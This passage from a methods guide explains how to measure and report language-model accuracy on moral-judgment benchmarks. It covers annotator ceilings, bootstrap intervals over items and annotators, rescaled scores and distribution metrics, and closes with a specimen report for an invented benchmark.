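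Rewriting items more freely can make their labels wrong. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) gives an example in which the original question was about two acts, leaving a hotel iron on and abandoning one's family. An automatic rewrite turned it into a question about the philosophical definition of "morally wrong", and a human expert judged the accompanying answer key incorrect. Evaluators should have people relabel the rewritten items.

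A model can score above the ceiling by learning its annotators' habits. Suppose the same three people label all the training and test items, and two of them always condemn broken promises. If 60% of the population would condemn each such act, the oracle, which has no information about who voted, would match a three-person majority 64.8% of the time on average. A model trained on these people's labels could learn to answer "wrong" every time and score 100% on these items. Using different annotators for the training and test data prevents this.

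Habits can also enter through the people who write the items, for instance if they describe wrong acts at greater length. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the ETHICS test data to reduce such cues. A common check is to hide part of each item, such as the act itself, and see whether a model still predicts the label. If it does, the remaining text contains a cue to the label. If it doesn't, there may still be a cue that depends on the hidden part. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Some items seemed hard because models failed when they saw only the second sentence, but models solved 15% of these items when they also saw a single word from the first.

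The ceiling itself may be wrong. Recalculating it from votes collected in the same way as the labels should be the first step because it takes the least work.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports a result that seems too good. When Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values that people had cited in their comments, the gap on the most divided dilemmas fell to 5 points. With only about 32 votes and 32 model answers per dilemma, even a model that knew the exact human share and drew its answers independently at that rate would be about 7 points off by chance. A leak therefore can't explain the 5-point gap, and luck is unlikely to, because the group has 324 dilemmas. Perhaps the answers varied less than independent draws would, in which case the 7-point limit does not apply. On 300 new dilemmas the average gap was 11 points, compared with 8 on the original set.

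An estimate of the ceiling can also be too high, which makes a good model look poor. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, which scores moral reasoning against criteria written by experts. They found that 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria be general enough. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so much of the models' apparent shortfall came from the criteria.

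Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own criteria. The criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had covered 68% to 72%. But the criteria from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, so a long list of standard considerations may be enough to score well on this measure.

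## Reporting a score with its ceiling

An accuracy of 85% could mean that a model has nearly matched the oracle, or that it often fails on clear wrongs. Readers can tell which only if the evaluator publishes more than the score. Six steps cover most of what they need:

1. Name the target population and the method of recruiting annotators from it. The score measures agreement with those people, and another population might have a different majority.
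2. State how many labels each item has, how many people gave them, and how many verdicts each person gave. Add pairwise agreement, kappa and the share of each answer. More labels per item raise the ceiling, and kappa is hard to interpret without the other figures.
3. Give the ceiling with an interval, the method and its assumptions. Three votes per item fit a wide range of ceilings, so a bare figure may depend more on the assumptions than on the votes.
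4. Give the model's score with an interval that covers the choice of both items and annotators, since another team would draw new ones of each.
5. Break down the score and the ceiling by how much people agreed. Models may match people on clear cases and diverge sharply on contested ones, a pattern that *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports for choices between patients, and an average can hide it.
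6. Report how often people and the model change their answers when an item is repeated, and how often when its wording changes. The intervals in the third and fourth steps do not cover a bias that comes from the wording.

### Published guidance and how often researchers follow it

Existing checklists already cover much of this. James recommends confidence intervals for agreement, a measure of how spread out the labels are, and a description of the annotators' training and the interface. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a definition of correctness and an explanation of why the reference answers are valid, which for a moral benchmark means stating what the labels represent.

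*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Developers who compare a model with people have to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They also have to report any differences between the tests given to people and to the model. Developers without a human comparison have to explain why. Reports on moral benchmarks also need to describe differences between the tests, because a study may ask people for their own view and the model to predict the average view.

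Researchers often leave such details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 language-processing papers in which people judged generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details, counting any mention, and the median paper had seven. Only 46% reported agreement between annotators, and 9% reported statistical metrics. None used a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a given difference. The review did not cover moral benchmarks. Its percentages are rough, because the trained coders matched the lead authors on only 81% of yes-or-no questions.

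The median sample in those papers was 170. With 170 items, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 85% extends more than five points either way, most of the 6.7-point distance to a ceiling of 91.7%. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that full reporting takes time and space, but they fit the essentials of their own study into one paragraph.

### An interval for both items and annotators

The bootstrap uses data from one study to estimate how much a score would vary if the study were repeated. A computer draws a random sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of these scores estimates the standard error.

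Drawing single verdicts would treat them as independent, but verdicts on the same item resemble each other, and so do verdicts from the same person. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows that this naive method can badly understate the error, and examines a method that draws items and people separately:

1. From the benchmark's annotators, draw the same number at random with replacement. Some will come up several times and others not at all.
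2. Draw the items in the same way.
3. Count each verdict once for every combination of its annotator and its item. If a person comes up twice and an item three times, that person's verdict on the item counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains.
4. Recalculate the score.
5. Repeat the first four steps about 2,000 times. The 95% interval is the original score plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the recalculated ones.

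Owen's formula for the true variance of an average explains why the annotators matter. If every annotator gives m verdicts and every item receives k, then:

variance = (m × annotator variance + k × item variance + remaining variance) / number of verdicts

Suppose a model matches 80% of 5,000 individual verdicts, five on each of 1,000 items. The total variance of a single match is .8 × .2 = .16. Suppose .004 of this comes from differences between annotators, .04 from differences between items, and .116 from everything else. The table shows the standard error from each method, in percentage points.

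| | 250 annotators, 20 verdicts each | 25 annotators, 200 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| Draw single verdicts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Draw items only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Draw items and annotators | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| True standard error | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With 25 annotators, drawing only items gives about half the true error. Drawing both items and annotators gives too large an error, especially when items have few labels, because the method counts the remaining variance three times. Owen notes that subtracting twice the naive variance corrects for this. Here the correction gives the true values, 0.9 and 1.5, but it could produce a negative variance in some datasets.

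Redrawing votes can also change an item's majority label. When five votes split 3 to 2, redrawing them reverses the majority about a third of the time. Across the invented test set with five labels per item, redrawing would change about 7% of the gold labels, so the recalculated scores would usually be too low. The fifth step therefore uses only the spread of these scores and centres the interval on the original score. Owen's proof covers averages, not majority votes, so the interval is approximate.

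In 2026, Pandita and colleagues ran simulations using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. They compared the accuracy of two simulated models using 5,000 labels. The p-value (the chance of a difference this large if the models were equally good) was .019 when they drew annotators separately for each item. It rose to .045, just below the usual threshold of .05, when they drew one set of annotators for all the items.

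Models also vary from run to run. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) treats repeated runs of one prompt as annotators and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then does a similar check across different prompts. This is a convenient equivalent of a retest, but the published intervals are probably too narrow because they come from drawing single answers.

### The rescaled score

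Some readers will want a single number that takes the ceiling into account. The rescaled score is the share of the distance from guessing to the ceiling that the model has covered:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

With an accuracy of 85%, chance at 50% and a ceiling of 91.7%, the rescaled score is (85 − 50)/(91.7 − 50), or .84. A model that guesses gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. The formula is the same as kappa's, except that the ceiling replaces perfect agreement.

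The 91.7% is the ceiling of the invented test set with three labels per item. A builder could only estimate this ceiling, and the rescaled score depends heavily on the estimate.

| Source of the ceiling | Ceiling | Rescaled score for 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement alone | 79.1% to 96.1% | 1.20 to .76 |
| Many four-vote tallies | 88.6% to 93.4% | .91 to .81 |
| BEST with three labels per item | 89.6% | .88 |
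| True value | 91.7% | .84 |

A one-point error in the ceiling changes the result by about .02, nearly as much as a one-point error in the accuracy. The effect is larger when the ceiling is close to chance. A model that scores 58% on very contested items gets .80 if their ceiling is 60%, but .67 if it is 62%.

The evaluator also chooses the value for chance. If 70% of the gold labels are "not wrong", a model can score 70% by always giving that answer. With 70% as the baseline, the rescaled score falls from .84 to .69. For the same problem in agreement measures, Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main baseline in advance and reporting raw agreement and at least one alternative. The same rule should apply here, or an evaluator could pick the baseline and ceiling that give the model the highest score.

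The raw score also has to stay visible because readers can't tell from the rescaled score alone how noisy the labels are. A model that scores 60% against a ceiling of 62% has a rescaled score of .83, almost the same as the model above, but the labels in that benchmark are so noisy that even the oracle does little better than a coin toss.

### Scoring a predicted distribution

Suppose people split 70 to 30 on whether an act is wrong. Model A predicts a split of 100 to 0 and model B predicts 65 to 35. Both favour the majority's answer, so both get full marks for accuracy, but distribution metrics score B higher because its split is closer to the human one.

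Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares, ignoring their signs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

model A: (|.70 − 1| + |.30 − 0|) / 2 = .30

model B: (|.70 − .65| + |.30 − .35|) / 2 = .05

Cross-entropy penalises a low predicted probability for an answer that many people gave:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of people × log of predicted probability)

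With natural logarithms, B scores .616. The best possible score is .611, which a model gets by predicting the 70 to 30 split exactly. A's score is infinite because A assigned zero probability to an answer that 30% of people chose. If A had predicted 99 to 1, its score would be 1.39.

One overconfident prediction can therefore dominate a model's average cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting human disagreement. The organizers dropped cross-entropy, citing research on its counterintuitive properties. For unordered answers they used Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates an act 5, a prediction that everyone will choose 4 has a Wasserstein distance of 1, while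 a prediction that everyone will choose 1 has a Wasserstein distance of 4. The total variation distance is 1 for both predictions.

Total variation, however, needs many votes per item. If the 70 to 30 item had only one vote, the expected distance would be .30 for A and .44 for B, so A, the worse prediction, would usually score better. Cross-entropy ranks the two correctly on average even with one vote. When items have few votes, a builder should therefore use cross-entropy and set a minimum probability for every answer, such as 1%, to avoid infinite scores. Lourie and colleagues recommend either metric for contested items.

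The number of labels also matters for training. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on pairs of sentences with 3 to 100 labels each. About ten labels per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the distribution of labels, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Kohli expects this difference to carry over to other tasks, but not the exact numbers.

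Distribution scores need reference points as much as accuracy does. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a group of models had a total variation distance of .49 from human labels, compared with .75 for a randomised baseline and .45 between two groups of people. Without those comparisons, .49 would look poor. As with accuracy, the oracle could do better than people do with each other, which here means a distance below .45.

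Accuracy should still appear beside the distribution score, as it does in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), because the two can give different impressions. On the pairs of actions in SCRUPLES, the best model of 2020 had an F1 of .783 against a ceiling of .846. Its cross-entropy was .566, compared with .693 for predicting an even split and an estimated .498 for the oracle. By cross-entropy, the model had covered only 65% of the distance from an even split to the oracle.

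### Matching people and answering well

If 70% of people think an act is wrong, a chatbot that tells 70% of users it is wrong and the other 30% that it isn't would match the population perfectly. But anyone who asked twice would get contradictory answers 42% of the time, for no reason related to their situation. A chatbot that gave everyone the same careful advice would get a worse distribution score. Evaluators can avoid rewarding random advice by asking the model to estimate what share of people would call the act wrong, instead of collecting many verdicts from it.

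Even a perfect estimate shows only that the model can predict what people think. If the 30% are prejudiced, the model has to predict their prejudice to score well. That is harmless in a survey tool, but a high score does not show that the model would give good advice.

A model can also match people's verdicts for different reasons, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* showed. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the values they cited, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2%. Part of this gap may arise because many different people wrote the comments. An evaluator who wants to make claims about moral reasoning should collect reasons as well as verdicts and report the two separately.

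### A specimen report

The benchmark below, *Promises and Favours*, is invented. Its items divide people in the same proportions as those in the invented test set, and its builder followed the earlier plan for repeats and wordings. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Labels represent | The majority view of adults in Canada who read English |
| Annotators | 500 members of a survey panel, with quotas for age, gender and province; 20 verdicts each |
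| Labels per item | 5 on each of 1,000 scored items; 25 on each of 200 more items, drawn at random from the same pool |
| Gold labels | 50% "wrong", 50% "not wrong" |
| Human agreement | Pairwise agreement 79.1% (77.5% to 80.7%); kappa .58 |
| Ceiling | 93.7% (91.8% to 95.6%), from the 200 extra items; assumes independent votes |
| Model's accuracy | 87.5% (85.3% to 89.7%), from drawing both items and annotators; one prompt, chosen in advance |
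| Rescaled score | .86 (.80 to .92), with chance at 50% |
| Predicted split | Average total variation distance of .12 on the 200 extra items; the oracle would get .05, and always predicting 100% for the majority's answer would give .14 |
| Retest of people | 300 returned after a week; 14% of verdicts reversed with the same wording and 20% with new wording, so wording affects about 8% |
| Retest of the model | 3% of verdicts reversed with the same wording and 6% with new wording, so wording affects about 3% |
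| Known biases | Only one person tells each story; the panel may be more patient than the public |
| Public data | Every verdict, with the annotator's code, wording, order and round |

| Votes on the item | Items | Model's accuracy | Ceiling | Model's misses | Oracle's expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 559 | 95.7% | 99.7% | 24 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 277 | 86.6% | 95.3% | 37 | 13 |
| 3 to 2 | 164 | 61.0% | 70.7% | 64 | 48 |
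| All | 1,000 | 87.5% | 93.7% | 125 | 63 |

The model missed 125 items, and noise in the labels can account for about half of them. Noise can't account for most of the 24 misses on unanimous items, so the developer should read those first. More than half of the misses were on items that split 3 to 2, but the oracle would miss almost as many of those items. The model was only slightly better at predicting how people divide than a rule that treats every majority as unanimous, so the developer should not advertise that it can recognise contested questions.
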